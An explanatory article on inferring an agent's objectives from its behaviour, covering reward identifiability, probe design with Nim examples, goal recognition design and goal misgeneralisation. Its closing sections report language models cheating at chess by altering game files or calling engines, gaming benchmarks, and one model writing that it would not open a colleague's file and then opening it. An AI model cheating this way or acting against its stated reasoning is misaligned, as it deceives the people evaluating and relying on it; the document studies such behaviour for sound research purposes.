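An observer often doesn't need to identify the reward fully. Rolland and colleagues prove that watching an agent in two environments is enough to predict its behaviour in a third if and only if watching it in the third would reveal nothing more about the reward. They tested this on a grid with wind, which blows the agent one extra square. No number of agents was enough to identify the reward there, because an agent can't influence the wind and so never reveals how much it prefers one wind direction to another. After watching four agents in four wind patterns, the observer learned nothing more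 from additional agents and could predict behaviour under a new pattern.

### What fails in board games

Several assumptions behind these results fail in board games, which end, alternate turns and usually can't return to their opening position.

Rolland and colleagues prove that if some feature of the position changes in a way that depends only on its own previous value, no number of environments identifies the reward. In Connect Four with the rule that play continues until the board is full, the number of discs is such a feature, because each move adds exactly one. A player who enjoys seeing 20 discs on the board will see them once in every game, so the enjoyment never affects a choice. Whose turn it is also depends only on whose turn it was before. An observer can avoid the problem with turns by treating B's reply as part of the environment, so that A moves at every step, but must then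 know how B plays.

A game's ending can help identify the objective. If the observer can assume that nothing counts after the game ends, the final position has a known reward of zero, which determines the constant that other results leave undetermined. A visible deadline can help even more. Cao and colleagues consider an agent with a fixed number of moves left, whose policy changes as the deadline approaches. With one move left, only the immediate reward and a known final payoff matter. With two left, the next position matters as well, so a single environment provides information that would otherwise require several. In their example, place A leads to B or C, B leads to A, and C leads to B. The agent can return to A in two steps or three, and a deadline of seven moves is long enough to identify the reward.

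However, this method requires the agent to be able to reach every position, including the start, after the same number of moves. Nim doesn't meet this requirement because removed counters never come back. A constant added to the reward for every move at (3,4,5) can't affect A, who makes one move there and never returns. Games in which pieces can go back and forth, such as chess, may repeat a position, but they don't meet the requirement either, because players alternate turns and a position can repeat only after an even number of single moves. For processes that end and whose rewards may change over time, *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that one environment identifies the reward only up to potential shaping and changes in places the agent never visits.

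Because play cannot return to an earlier position, some positions also have very few moves leading to them. Suppose that the order of the piles matters, B plays at random, and A wants the last counter. Suppose also that A gets a bonus of 1 whenever it faces (1,4,5) or (3,2,5), and a penalty of 1 whenever it faces (2,3,5). These positions have ten counters, so they can arise only if both players start by taking a single counter.

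| A's opening move | Position B faces | Replies that affect A's bonus | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| One from the first pile | (2,4,5) | (1,4,5): +1; (2,3,5): −1 | 0 |
| One from the second pile | (3,3,5) | (2,3,5): −1; (3,2,5): +1 | 0 |
| Any other move | Various | None | 0 |

The bonus therefore never changes A's policy, even if A is noisy. Limiting both players to two counters per turn would separate a player who wants the last counter from one who just follows the XOR rule, but it wouldn't reveal the bonus, because B would still be equally likely to give each of the replies in the table. A different B would help reveal it. If B always took one counter from the first pile, A would get the bonus by opening in the first pile and the penalty by taking one counter from the second.

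Restricting the candidates is usually more practical than finding enough versions of B. Rolland and colleagues do this by assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. In their model of a firm facing unpredictable changes in productivity, two environments gave a matrix of rank 552, but identification needed a rank of 799. Once they assumed that the reward depended only on sales, remaining capital and investment, the same two environments identified all three weights exactly. In Nim, an observer who assumes that only the result matters has one unknown, the difference in value to A between taking the last counter and leaving it to B. One choice by a perfect A at (1,3) gives the sign of that difference. However, the observer has then ruled out the ten-counter bonus by assumption, without testing for it.

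### Several players with one objective

Several players who share an objective can take the place of several environments. Two players who look different distances ahead provide two discount factors, but the theorems assume that the observer knows both. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) studied the case where the observer doesn't know them. If the observer assumes the wrong discount factors, either no reward fits all the players, or exactly one does and it may be wrong.

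In one of Yao and colleagues' small test problems, with two players, every pair of discount factors they tried gave a unique reward that reproduced both policies, but about 40% of those rewards worked badly in new tasks. They then added a third player and searched all combinations of discount factors in steps of 0.01. Only the true discount factors fitted, both in this problem and in two others. Each extra player adds nk equations but only n unknown values and one unknown discount factor, so a wrong combination is less likely to fit by chance.

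Observing players of different skill can also help pin down the objective without changing the environment. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) assume that the observer knows an upper limit on how far each player falls short of the best possible average reward. Each player's feasible set contains every reward function under which the shortfall is within that player's limit, and the observer again takes the intersection of these sets.

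In the earlier row of places S, Y and X, suppose another agent with the same objective starts at Y and never leaves. Its average reward is r, while walking to X would bring an average of 1. If the observer knows that this agent falls short of the best possible average by at most 0.5, r must be at least 0.5. From the perfect agent in the same environment, the observer could infer only that r was between −9 and 1. But if the observer overestimates the imperfect agent and sets the limit at 0.2, it will conclude that r is at least 0.8, which excludes the true value of 0.5.

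Kim and colleagues prove that observing imperfect players can be enough to recover the set of rewards that fit an unobserved perfect player, given correct upper limits on how far each imperfect player falls short. None of them needs to be nearly perfect, but together they must rule out every badly wrong reward, which requires limits close to their actual shortfalls. No number of players can rule out a constant reward, because every player is optimal under it.

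### Rewards that depend on what happens next

The positive results so far assume that reward depends only on the position, or on the position and the move. They no longer hold if reward can also depend on where the move leads. Skalse and colleagues prove (Theorem 4.2) that a reward can then fit an agent perfectly in one environment and imply almost anything in another. For every move whose consequences differ between the two environments, we can choose any average reward in the second and find a reward function that produces it without changing any average in the first.

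The construction adds a side bet that averages zero in the first environment. Suppose a move has two equally likely outcomes there, and the true reward is zero for both. A reward of 50 for one outcome and −50 for the other also averages zero. If the chances change to 60% for the first outcome and 40% for the second, the average becomes 10. If they change only to 51% and 49%, the bet has to be ten times as large to have the same effect, so if the observer can limit the size of the rewards, small changes in the chances have only a small effect. That limit doesn't give the same protection when a move leads to an outcome it never led to before, because the observer learned nothing about that outcome's reward from the first environment.

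A bet of this kind can make a Nim player lose on purpose. At (1,3), A can leave (1,2), to which B has three replies. Suppose A gains 2 if B replies by leaving (1,1) and loses 1 after either of the others. If B moves at random, the bet averages zero, so A plays exactly like someone who only wants the last counter. If B always replies with (1,1), which is B's winning move, a player who only wants the last counter still leaves (1,1) at once and wins, but the player with the bet leaves (1,2), loses the game and collects 2.

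Cao and colleagues note that in a single environment, specifying a reward for each outcome is equivalent to specifying only the average reward for each move. When the consequences of a move change, its average reward changes too, unless the reward depends only on the move itself. The two-environment theorems assume that it does. This assumption fits the effort of making a move better than it fits a prize for the outcome. When B's reply is part of the environment, A's chance of winning on the next reply depends on B, so the observer should attach the prize to the final position rather than to A's move.

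Attaching rewards to positions also limits side bets, because a bonus for facing (1,1) applies however the position arises and so affects A's other choices. The ten-counter bonus went undetected only because so few moves lead to the positions it rewards.

Potential shaping is even harder to rule out than a side bet. If rewards may depend on the next position, changing the consequences of moves can't reveal it. Changing the discount factor can, because the extra terms then no longer cancel. Skalse and Abate prove that data which leave potential shaping open therefore can't guarantee good behaviour under a different discount factor. Changing the agent's starting position doesn't cause this problem. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that a reward with the right optimal policies for one starting position has them for every other, because those policies already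 cover all positions.

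## How can a probe be designed to separate candidate objectives?

The theorems on sufficient environments establish what an observer could learn from the right games, but the observer still has to find those games. A practical search starts with a list of candidate objectives. For every position they could set up, the observer works out which moves are optimal under each candidate. They look for separating positions, in which two candidates share no optimal move. They then put the agent in such a position, record its move and update the odds between the candidates.

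The table applies this procedure to three objectives for Nim.

| Candidate objective | (3,4,5), ordinary rules | (1,3), ordinary rules | (1,4,2), at most two counters per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the last counter | take 2 from the 3 | take 2 from the 3 | take the 2 |
| Avoid the last counter | take 2 from the 3 | take the 3 | take 1 from the 2 |
| Follow the XOR rule | take 2 from the 3 | take 2 from the 3 | take 1 from the 4 |

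A's opening move from (3,4,5) can't separate these candidates, but if A plays perfectly, one move at (1,3) shows whether it wants to take the last counter or avoid it. The observer can distinguish wanting the last counter from just following the XOR rule by limiting both players to two counters per turn. Under that limit, only the remainder of each pile after division by three affects who can win, so piles of 1, 4 and 2 are equivalent to piles of 1, 1 and 2. Each candidate has a different optimal move from piles of 1, 4 and 2, so a single choice there separates all three.

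If A makes mistakes, one choice isn't conclusive. For the noisy player with β = 3 described earlier, two moves from (1,3) to (1,1) multiply by about 400 the odds that A wants the last counter rather than wants to avoid it, provided the second move isn't just habit.

Positions are less reliable as probes when the candidate objectives share some, but not all, of their optimal moves. At (1,3,3), leaving unequal piles rules out a preference for equal piles, but taking the single counter fits both a player with that preference and one who only wants to win.

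### Kinds of probe

Positions near the end make good probes because few moves remain and their consequences are easy to work out. Positions too near the end are unsuitable, though, because the result is settled once only single counters are left.

An observer can use positions that normal play never reaches to distinguish a player with a goal from one who has memorised a set of moves. If A plays perfectly from (3,4,5), A never faces (2,4,4), where the only winning move out of ten is to take the whole pile of 2. If A finds that move, the evidence favours, by ten to one, a player who works out how to win over one who guesses in unfamiliar positions. The observer can also put A in a lost position, such as (1,4,5), where A's choice may reveal a secondary aim or a belief about B. For example, a player in a hurry might take the whole pile of 5 instead of setting a trap by taking one counter.

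Wanting to win and wanting the last counter coincide throughout normal Nim, but changing the winning condition separates them. Suppose the observer tells A at (1,3) that whoever takes the last counter now loses. A should take the pile of 3 if it wants to win, whatever counts as winning, but should still leave (1,1) if it wants the last counter for its own sake. Changing the scoring can do the same in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. If mutual defection paid 3 points and mutual cooperation paid 1, someone who cooperated only to earn points would have little reason to continue.

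A handicap is useful when a player is so far ahead that most moves are equally good. A Go program that gives away points in won games may be indifferent to them or may be bad at counting them. If a handicap makes the game close, an indifferent program has a reason to keep its points, while one that miscounts will probably go on losing them.

A weaker opponent makes it harder to lose on purpose without being obvious, as Armstrong found when his daughter missed the opportunities he left her. Suppose A secretly wants B to take the last counter at normal Nim. If B plays perfectly to win, three of A's four moves at (1,3) lead to that result. If A picks one of the three at random, the evidence favours a deliberate loser by only about 8 to 1 over a noisy player who is trying to win. If B moves at random, A can be sure of losing only by taking the pile of 3, which is the mistake the noisy player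 makes least often. The evidence then favours the deliberate loser by about 36 to 1. Both figures assume A knows how B plays.

### A small bonus on a tied move

None of these probes shows whether a player who always takes the single counter at (1,3,3) prefers that move or is indifferent. Economists have the same problem in revealed-preference theory, which infers what people like from what they choose. *Revealed preference and indifferent selection* (Danan, 2006) treats an agent's choices and tastes as two separate rankings. The agent must choose an option it strictly prefers, but if it likes two options equally, it may choose either one and may pick the same one every time. A choice is therefore compatible with both preference and indifference, however often the agent repeats it.

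A probe can distinguish indifference from preference by adding a small bonus to the option that the agent didn't choose. An indifferent agent will switch for any bonus, however small, while an agent with a real preference will refuse a bonus that is small enough. The statistician Leonard Savage suggested this test in 1954, and Danan develops it as a better alternative to the usual assumption that an indifferent agent will visibly randomise, which is much like assuming that a perfect player eventually uses every optimal move. Danan finds the usual assumption hard to justify, because an indifferent agent has no reason to avoid picking the same option each time.

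At (1,3,3), the observer could offer A a bonus for taking one counter from the first pile of 3 instead. If A values equal piles at 5% of a win, it will refuse a bonus worth 1% of a win and accept one worth 6%. If A accepts the 1% bonus, the observer learns only that any preference for equal piles is worth less than 1% of a win. No finite series of offers can show that A is exactly indifferent.

The test also needs assumptions about the agent's tastes. In Danan's example, somebody choosing between bundles of two goods always takes the one with the larger total, and breaks ties by taking the one with more of the first good. This person might care about the first good only as a tie-breaker, might care only about the total, or might not care about anything. Danan proves that the choices determine the tastes if the tastes are continuous, so that a tiny change in an option can't reverse a strict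 preference, and if there is always a slightly different option that the agent likes more. Of the three possibilities in the example, only the second meets both conditions.

Continuity rules out a kind of secondary objective that many game programs have. If A prefers equal piles only when everything else is tied, including the bonus, any bonus will make it switch and it will look indifferent. Conversely, a program that plays the first winning move it finds may ignore the bonus, and so appear to strongly prefer a move that it chose only because of its search order.

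Bouacida (2021), in *Identifying Choice Correspondences*, used small bonuses to find all of each person's best options. The 214 subjects chose among four paid tasks: addition, spell-checking, copying and a memory task. They could select any number of tasks, and a random draw decided which of those they had to do. Each subject chose from every combination of two or more tasks, once without a bonus and once with a bonus that rose with the number of tasks selected, up to one cent.

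Without the bonus, a subject has no reason to list every task they like equally, so the selection may leave out some of the best ones, but with the bonus they may add a slightly worse task for the money. When the two selections match, they give the exact set of best tasks. The selections matched in every combination for 18% of subjects, and Bouacida could set upper and lower limits on the sets for another 40%. Indifference was common, since 54% of all selections contained more than one task. It became less common when subjects had more information about the tasks, but remained widespread even among those who had practised them first.

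### Making goals separate early

The search for probes can be automated. Keren, Gal and Karpas (2014), in *Goal Recognition Design*, ask how to change an environment so that any agent reveals its goal as early as possible. They measure an environment by its worst-case distinctiveness, the largest number of moves an optimal agent can make while its path is still the start of an optimal path to more than one goal. A lower number is better for the observer.

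One example is an airport hall with one entrance and two exits. In the coordinates used in *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* (Pozanco, Pereira and Borrajo, 2024), a traveller starts at (2,0) and heads for the exit at (0,4) or (4,4), moving one square at a time. The traveller can walk four steps straight ahead before turning left or right, so the worst-case distinctiveness is 4. A single barrier directly in front of the entrance reduces it to 0, because the traveller must turn on the first step. Both exits are six steps away with or without the barrier.

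We can apply the same measure to the two opposed objectives in Nim by counting only A's moves. From (3,4,5), A can make as many as four moves that are optimal under both objectives. This happens if B always takes one counter, which leaves A with (1,4,4), then (3,4), then (2,3), before A faces a position with only one big pile. From (1,3), A has no move that is optimal under both.

Checking every path is slow in large environments. Keren and colleagues instead use a planning program to find routes for two imaginary travellers, one for each goal, with a small discount ε for every step they take together. The discount makes them stay together as long as possible. In the airport, ε must be less than 1/6, so that the total discount is always less than one step and neither traveller takes a detour to get it. The point where they separate gives the worst-case distinctiveness.

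The barrier works because the travellers take shortest paths and always go where they intend to. A 2020 survey by Keren, Gal and Karpas, also titled *Goal Recognition Design*, describes what happens without these assumptions. If a traveller sometimes ends up in a neighbouring square by accident, a first step to the right no longer proves that they are heading for the goal on the right. If a traveller will walk four extra steps to hide their destination, they can go all the way to the wrong exit before crossing to the one they want, and the observer needs a longer barrier. The survey also mentions work on games in which the observer changes features of the environment during play to provoke an opponent into revealing its intentions.

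The same tools can hide goals. Pozanco and colleagues remove four possible moves from the airport, which forces every optimal traveller to take four steps before their goal becomes clear. *WoRD* (2026) introduces a method for inferring a moving agent's destination from noisy measurements, and notes that long shared routes remain a difficulty for observers who can't redesign anything.

People don't always take shortest paths. In *Data-Driven Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents*, Kasumba, Yu and colleagues (2024) therefore base their designs on a model of how people actually move. They asked 200 online workers to play 15 navigation games each on a grid of 36 squares, and trained a neural network to predict the next step. On data from workers who weren't in the training set, the network predicted 84% of steps correctly, compared with 71% for a model that assumed shortest paths.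 They trained a second network to predict the worst-case distinctiveness of a grid, so they could search for good changes without recalculating every path. On grids of 169 squares, methods that guarantee the best set of changes couldn't finish a single case within an hour.

In a second experiment, the researchers generated 30 grids and made three altered versions of each by blocking or unblocking up to 20 squares. They assigned each of 200 recruited workers to the original grids or to one of the three altered sets. People heading for different goals shared the fewest actions on the grids designed with the learned model of human movement. Those grids also made it easiest for a program to infer a person's goal from the first part of their route.

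The second of these results is weaker evidence than it seems, because the program that inferred the goals used the same learned model as the design method. Grids designed around that model may have had an advantage. The count of shared actions doesn't depend on any model, and it also favours this design.

### Choosing environments where a wrong guess is costly

Goal recognition design needs a short list of goals. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start instead with a probability distribution over reward functions. After each demonstration by a human expert, their method updates the distribution and chooses the next environment. For an environment T, a policy π and a possible reward function R, the loss is the difference between the best achievable value and the value that π achieves. The method chooses the environment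 that solves

max_T min_π E_R[ V*(R, T) − V^π(R, T) ]

The expectation is the Bayesian regret, which is the average loss over the reward functions that the observer still considers possible. For each environment, the inner minimum is attained by the policy that best compromises between these reward functions. The outer maximum selects the environment where this policy's regret is largest, which is where knowing the true reward would help most.

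In Nim, suppose that A is equally likely to want the last counter or to want to avoid it, and that success is worth 1. One of the players has to take the last counter, so any policy's chances of satisfying the two objectives add up to 1. From (1,3), a player who knew the objective could always satisfy it, so using a single policy for both objectives loses ½ on average. This loss is the Bayesian regret. From (1,1), B always gets the last counter, so knowing the objective doesn't help and the regret is 0. From (3,4,5), the regret is also ½, because a full game always includes a position where the objectives require different moves. Bayesian regret measures how much the difference between objectives matters over a whole game, but not how late it can appear, which is measured by worst-case distinctiveness.

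Choosing environments by regret, rather than just to reduce uncertainty, keeps the observer from wasting demonstrations on rewards that never affect good behaviour, or on impossible tasks, where every policy does equally badly. Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that if the largest regret over all available environments is zero, the average of the remaining reward functions gives an optimal policy in each of them. The observer can then stop, although the true reward may still be unknown.

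In one experiment, an observer inferred rewards from an expert's demonstrations in a maze with three goal squares worth 1 each and lava squares worth −1. The observer could move obstacles but not goals or lava, and saw two demonstrations in each maze it chose. After three mazes, it had located all three goals and most of the lava. An observer who used the same maze each time found only the nearest goal, because the expert had no reason to go further. An observer who used three randomly generated mazes also missed some goals, and random obstacles sometimes made the task impossible.

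In harder problems, much of the benefit came from variety. The next table gives results for a continuous maze and three simulated robots. A new policy was trained on the inferred reward, then tested in environments the observer hadn't seen. Scores are scaled so that 0 is random behaviour and 100 is the expert's performance.

| Task | Environments chosen by regret | Environments chosen at random | One environment |
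|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous maze | 71 | 53 | 52 |
| Hopper | 52 | 56 | 34 |
| HalfCheetah | 35 | 40 | 16 |
| Swimmer | 69 | 53 | 44 |

Choosing environments by regret helped in the maze and with Swimmer. With the other two robots, random choice did about as well, within the uncertainty of the scores. For Swimmer, a program that only copied the expert's moves scored 130, so good performance in a new environment doesn't show that an observer has inferred the right reward.

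### Searching for cases where a proxy fails

Researchers who train an agent usually know what they want it to do, but not which other objectives would have produced the same behaviour in training. In 2022, Langosco et al. and Shah et al. showed that agents can remain capable in new situations but pursue the wrong objective, which they called goal misgeneralisation. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al. look for training situations that expose it.

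In one environment, a mouse should find a piece of cheese in a maze. The cheese is usually in the top left corner, so the proxy goal "go to the corner" mostly leads to the same behaviour as the true goal "go to the cheese". A level, meaning one layout of the maze, is proxy non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. It is C-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls short of the best possible result under the true goal by more than C.

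Under these definitions, it matters which goal is the true one and which is the proxy. Suppose the true goal is to win and the proxy is to win while preferring equal piles. The position (1,3,3) is then non-distinguishing, because every optimal policy for the proxy wins. If the goals are swapped, the position becomes distinguishing, because a player who only wants to win may leave unequal piles. The condition for a separating position is stricter, because no move there can be optimal under both objectives.

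Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that ordinary training can yield a policy that pursues a proxy when distinguishing levels are rare. Their first theorem assumes that results lie between 0 and 1, that a fraction α of training levels are distinguishing, and that training finds some policy whose average result is within ε of the best. If α is at most ε, one of the acceptable policies pursues the proxy on every level. It loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most α. If a fraction β of levels are C-distinguishing after training, the same policy's average result there is more than βC below the best.

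For example, if the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training mazes, a mouse that always runs to the corner can be within 0.01 of the best average score. It may fail almost every time if the cheese is away from the corner in every maze. The theorem proves that this policy can pass training, but it doesn't prove that training will produce such a policy.

Their second theorem concerns training against an adversary. The regret of policy π on level θ is

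G(π; θ) = max_π′ V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

where V is the value under the true goal. The adversary picks levels to make the agent's regret as large as possible, and the agent learns to make this worst case as small as possible. Because the agent can see which level it is in, some policy is optimal in all of them, and its worst-case regret is zero. Any policy within ε of this minimum therefore has a regret of at most ε on every mixture of levels, including the mixture it meets after training. A mouse that ignored the cheese couldn't pass, because the adversary would keep moving the cheese away from the corner.

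This guarantee covers only levels that the adversary can choose. It also requires the reward signal to be correct in rare cases, where designers are most likely to have made a mistake.

In experiments with the corner maze, ordinary training on randomly drawn levels needed about 10% distinguishing levels before the mouse reliably went for the cheese. With an adversary, 1% was enough. Ordinary training also needed only 1% when the proxy was a dish that usually held the cheese. The most flexible adversary, when it could calculate the exact regret, prevented goal misgeneralisation at every nonzero proportion tested, down to one level in 100,000.

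In the third environment, the agent earned rewards for opening chests, which used up keys. Training levels mostly had three keys and ten chests, so collecting every key was a good plan. The distinguishing levels had ten keys and three chests, so an agent that valued keys for their own sake would waste time collecting more than it needed. Training with the same flexible adversary did worse than ordinary training when the adversary had to estimate regret from the agent's best result so far. The agent seldom did well on levels with few chests, so these estimates missed much of its regret.

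An adversary can only select levels that it encounters. When training contained no levels that distinguished the objectives, the flexible adversary could still prevent goal misgeneralisation if its random edits could create them, for instance by moving the cheese out of the corner.

These methods change the agent during training, but a researcher could use the same search to find probes for a trained agent. Levels where the agent has high regret under the intended goal are natural places to look for a proxy goal.

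### What a probe can miss

A probe can separate only the objectives the observer has listed. If A moves from (1,3) to (1,1), the observer can reject the objective of avoiding the last counter, but A may like equal piles or taking counters in twos. If turns are limited to two counters and A takes the whole pile of 2 at (1,4,2), the observer can reject the XOR rule, but a player who enjoys emptying piles would make the same move. Each unlisted objective needs its own probe, which the observer can design only after thinking of that objective. The regret-maximising adversary needs only the intended goal, so the observer doesn't have to list proxies. However, the observer learns from high regret only that something is wrong, not what the agent is pursuing instead.

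If A takes one counter from the pile of 4 under the new limit, it may be following the XOR rule for its own sake, or it may want the last counter and not have worked out how the limit changes the game. To distinguish these, the observer could let A practise under the new limit. Repeated losses give A a reason to change its move if it wants the last counter, but not if it is following the rule for its own sake. If A is a learning program, though, practice may also change the objective the observer is trying to find.

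Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured two other scores to check whether agents failed on distinguishing levels because they lacked the ability to succeed. Agents from ordinary training that failed on these levels still did well on non-distinguishing ones, and they scored highly on the proxy goal in the levels where they failed. A mouse that couldn't find its way through unfamiliar mazes would have failed to reach the corner, which was the proxy goal, as well as the cheese.

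## Do these methods work on trained AI agents?

In the corner maze, the researchers knew which proxy goal to look for, but nobody has a complete list of candidate objectives for a language model. Researchers usually start from an instruction and look for a situation where two ways of following it lead to different actions.

Palisade Research, which looks for dangerous behaviour in AI systems, ran a test of this kind in early 2025. It told seven language models to win a game of chess against Stockfish, which plays far better than any of them. The models played Black (Fortune, 2025) and entered their moves through a command line that also let them reach other files on the computer. They could write down their reasoning before each move, and the researchers could read it.

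In an ordinary game, wanting to win and wanting to win by legal play lead to the same moves, because a legal win satisfies both. The two objectives can lead to different moves when no legal move wins. In Nim, for example, if B must move from (1,4,5), all ten legal moves lose to perfect play. If B could secretly skip a turn, A would have to move from (1,4,5), and B could win. A player who wants to win by any means should skip, and one who would rather lose honestly than win by cheating should make a legal move. But if B values a dishonest win exactly as much as a loss, all eleven options are tied, and B may skip out of habit or by chance. An unwinnable game therefore distinguishes "win" from "win by legal play" only if the second objective ranks an honest loss above a dishonest win.

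Palisade's researchers ran hundreds of games with each model. According to TIME, OpenAI's o1-preview tried to interfere with 37% of its games, and DeepSeek's R1 with 11%. The other five models, which included OpenAI's newer o1 and o3-mini, never did so without a hint from the researchers. Only o1-preview succeeded, in 6% of its games, or about one attempt in six.

These rates are approximate, because developers can change a model without telling its users. In early runs, which the researchers left out of the results, o1-preview interfered more often. They suspected that OpenAI had since tightened its safeguards. A model that plays on and loses may prefer an honest loss, but it may also not have noticed that it could interfere, or have learned only to avoid this particular trick.

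### Was it cheating?

In one game, o1-preview wrote that its task was to beat a powerful engine, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game". It may have cared more about winning than about the rules. Critics of the study thought the model might instead have reached a reasonable conclusion about what the researchers wanted.

Critics pointed out that changing a game file isn't always cheating. A programmer might do it to see how Stockfish handles a lost position. It is cheating when people treat the game as a test of chess skill, but this task looked more like a puzzle with a trick solution. The models had wide access to the computer, the instructions encouraged them to look around, and they couldn't beat the opponent by playing chess. If the critics are right, the result is better evidence of unclear instructions than of a flaw in the models.

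Defenders replied that people nearly always play chess by the standard rules, that the models know those rules, and that most of the models kept to them. The critics answered that a model can know the rules without knowing whether it is playing chess or solving a puzzle that involves chess. The differences between models don't settle the argument, since they could come from different motives or different guesses about what the researchers wanted.

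An observer can't tell these explanations apart by counting how often a model interferes. An agent that wants to win by any means acts just like one that wants to do what the user asked but believes the user would accept any kind of win. Clearer instructions should change the behaviour of the second agent but not the first.

### Changing one sentence

In *CheatBench*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried this on newer models, using a chess test from Goodhart Labs. The agent plays an unnamed opponent, again Stockfish, and has access to a chess engine. Asking that engine for help during the game counts as cheating. The original instructions gave the purpose as measuring the agent's ability to beat the best chess programs. Phan and colleagues changed only that sentence, replacing it with one about measuring "your chess ability with other players".

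| Model | Games with cheating, original sentence | Games with cheating, new sentence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 18 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 6 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The critics of the earlier study were right that this behaviour depends heavily on how a model reads the task. However, the new sentence also drops the demand to beat a strong opponent, so some of the fall in cheating may come from a weaker incentive to win. Twenty games are also too few to rule out occasional cheating, since a model that cheats in 14% of games would have about a 5% chance of not cheating in any of the 20.

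Impossible tasks aren't the whole explanation, because some agents cheat even in games they could win legally. CheatBench, the researchers' own benchmark, includes chess and Go games against another language model that start from a position favourable to the agent. The agent can win these games legally, so honest play fits both objectives, but calling a chess or Go engine is still evidence against "win by legal play". Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro never called an engine. Fable 5.1 called one in 2% of games, GPT-6 Astra in 25%, Gemini 3.8 Flash in 93% and Grok 4.7 in 100%.

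A model's behaviour in one kind of task is a poor guide to its behaviour in another. DeepSeek V4 Pro never cheated at board games but cheated every time in five of the benchmark's other nine categories. The software that connects a model to its tools can also affect how often it cheats. When Phan and colleagues replaced the developer's own software with a general-purpose alternative, the average cheating rate of Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 rose from 42% to 97%. An observer who attributes an objective to the model may therefore be describing the model and its software together.

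The researchers also added reminders to the instructions. The table gives average scores over all ten categories. Nine measure how often the agent cheats, and the tenth measures how far it shifts its estimates towards the user's views.

| Model | No reminder | "Submit your own work" | "Don't cheat!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 47% | 4% | 3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46% | 16% | 13% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 37% | 22% | 17% |
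| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 80% | 59% |

Astra's sharp fall could mean that it wants to do what the user wants and had taken silence as permission. It could also mean that it wants a high score and has realised that somebody may be checking. Phan and colleagues mostly avoid explicit bans in the benchmark, partly because a ban suggests to the agent that somebody may be checking.

The cause of the behaviour is also uncertain. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on reasoning substantially increases the behaviour, and that models exploit flaws in their tasks more often when they put more effort into reasoning. The paper could not determine how much of the behaviour comes from tricks that training had rewarded and how much from the general style of reasoning it produces. This matters for prediction because a habit of using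 one trick might disappear in a new situation, while an agent that reasons its way towards a high score could find a new trick.

To investigate why a model acted as it did, Anthropic's researchers consider what it seemed to believe, what alternatives it had, what it wrote in its reasoning, and how small changes to the situation affected its behaviour. They treat the written reasoning with caution, and an example from CheatBench supports this. After the checker in a protein design test had rejected seven of its designs, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it shouldn't look at a colleague's submission, then opened the file in its next action.

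### When the agent's beliefs are unknown

An observer who knows exactly what an agent wants may still be unable to predict its choices in a new situation. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) works out how much the observer can infer. The paper assumes that the agent always chooses what it believes is best. It also assumes that the agent correctly predicts the effects of every decision in its original environment, a property the paper calls grounding. The observer sees the agent's decisions and how well they turned out, but doesn't know what the agent believes would happen if the environment changed.

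Their example is a medical system that chooses between two treatments. In the original environment, 40% of patients have healthy blood pressure. The system then moves to a group of patients who also take a drug that gives everyone healthy blood pressure. The table gives two sets of beliefs that both match everything the system has seen so far.

| | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Good outcomes in the original environment | 40% | 60% |
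| Good outcomes with the drug, first set of beliefs | 20% | 80% |
| Good outcomes with the drug, second set of beliefs | 80% | 40% |
| Possible range with the drug | 20% to 80% | 40% to 100% |

The ranges are wide because the data come from patients whose blood pressure was healthy without the drug. Treatment 1 worked for all of them, so it must work for at least 40% of all patients. The other 60% could all do well or all do badly once the drug changes their blood pressure. Because the ranges for the two treatments overlap, the observer can't rule out either choice.

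Bellot and colleagues call an agent weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one. When outcomes are either good (Y = 1) or bad and the agent has no other information about the patient, their Theorem 1 reduces to a comparison of the two ranges. The observer can rule out decision d* if and only if some other decision d satisfies

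P_d(Y = 1, z) > P_d*(Y = 1, z) + 1 − P_d*(z)

Here z is the condition that the new environment imposes, here healthy blood pressure. The left side is the worst possible result of d, and the right side is the best possible result of d*. If treatment 1 still worked for everyone with healthy blood pressure and treatment 0 worked for half of them, the observer could rule out treatment 0 when more than two thirds of the original patients had healthy blood pressure.

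Prediction is easiest when the new situation was already common in the old environment. This complicates probe design, because positions that normal play never reaches are useful for separating objectives but also leave the most room for the agent to have unexpected beliefs. The assumptions of perfect choice and grounding also make the observer's task easier. A real agent may misjudge even its original environment.

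### Evidence from inside the model

Researchers can learn something about an agent's beliefs by examining its internal activity. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines this approach with behavioural tests of GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with public parameters. The model received a map of a grid as text and had to reach a goal square one step at a time. The grids were 7 to 15 squares wide and ranged from open rooms to mazes.

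The model chose an optimal move 97% of the time on the smallest grids and 79% of the time on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference.

The researchers also tested how the model broke ties. They built grids with two equally short paths to the goal, one of which contained a key that opened nothing. The model collected the key in 67% of runs. A tendency to start by moving right could also make the model favour one path. When the researchers ran the same grids without the key, though, the model's routes with and without it overlapped by only 66% on average. This suggests that the key made a difference, although the model's moves also vary by chance from run to run.

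In another grid with a useless key, the model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistakes were moves towards it. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. An observer who didn't know the instructions might have concluded that its objective was to collect keys.

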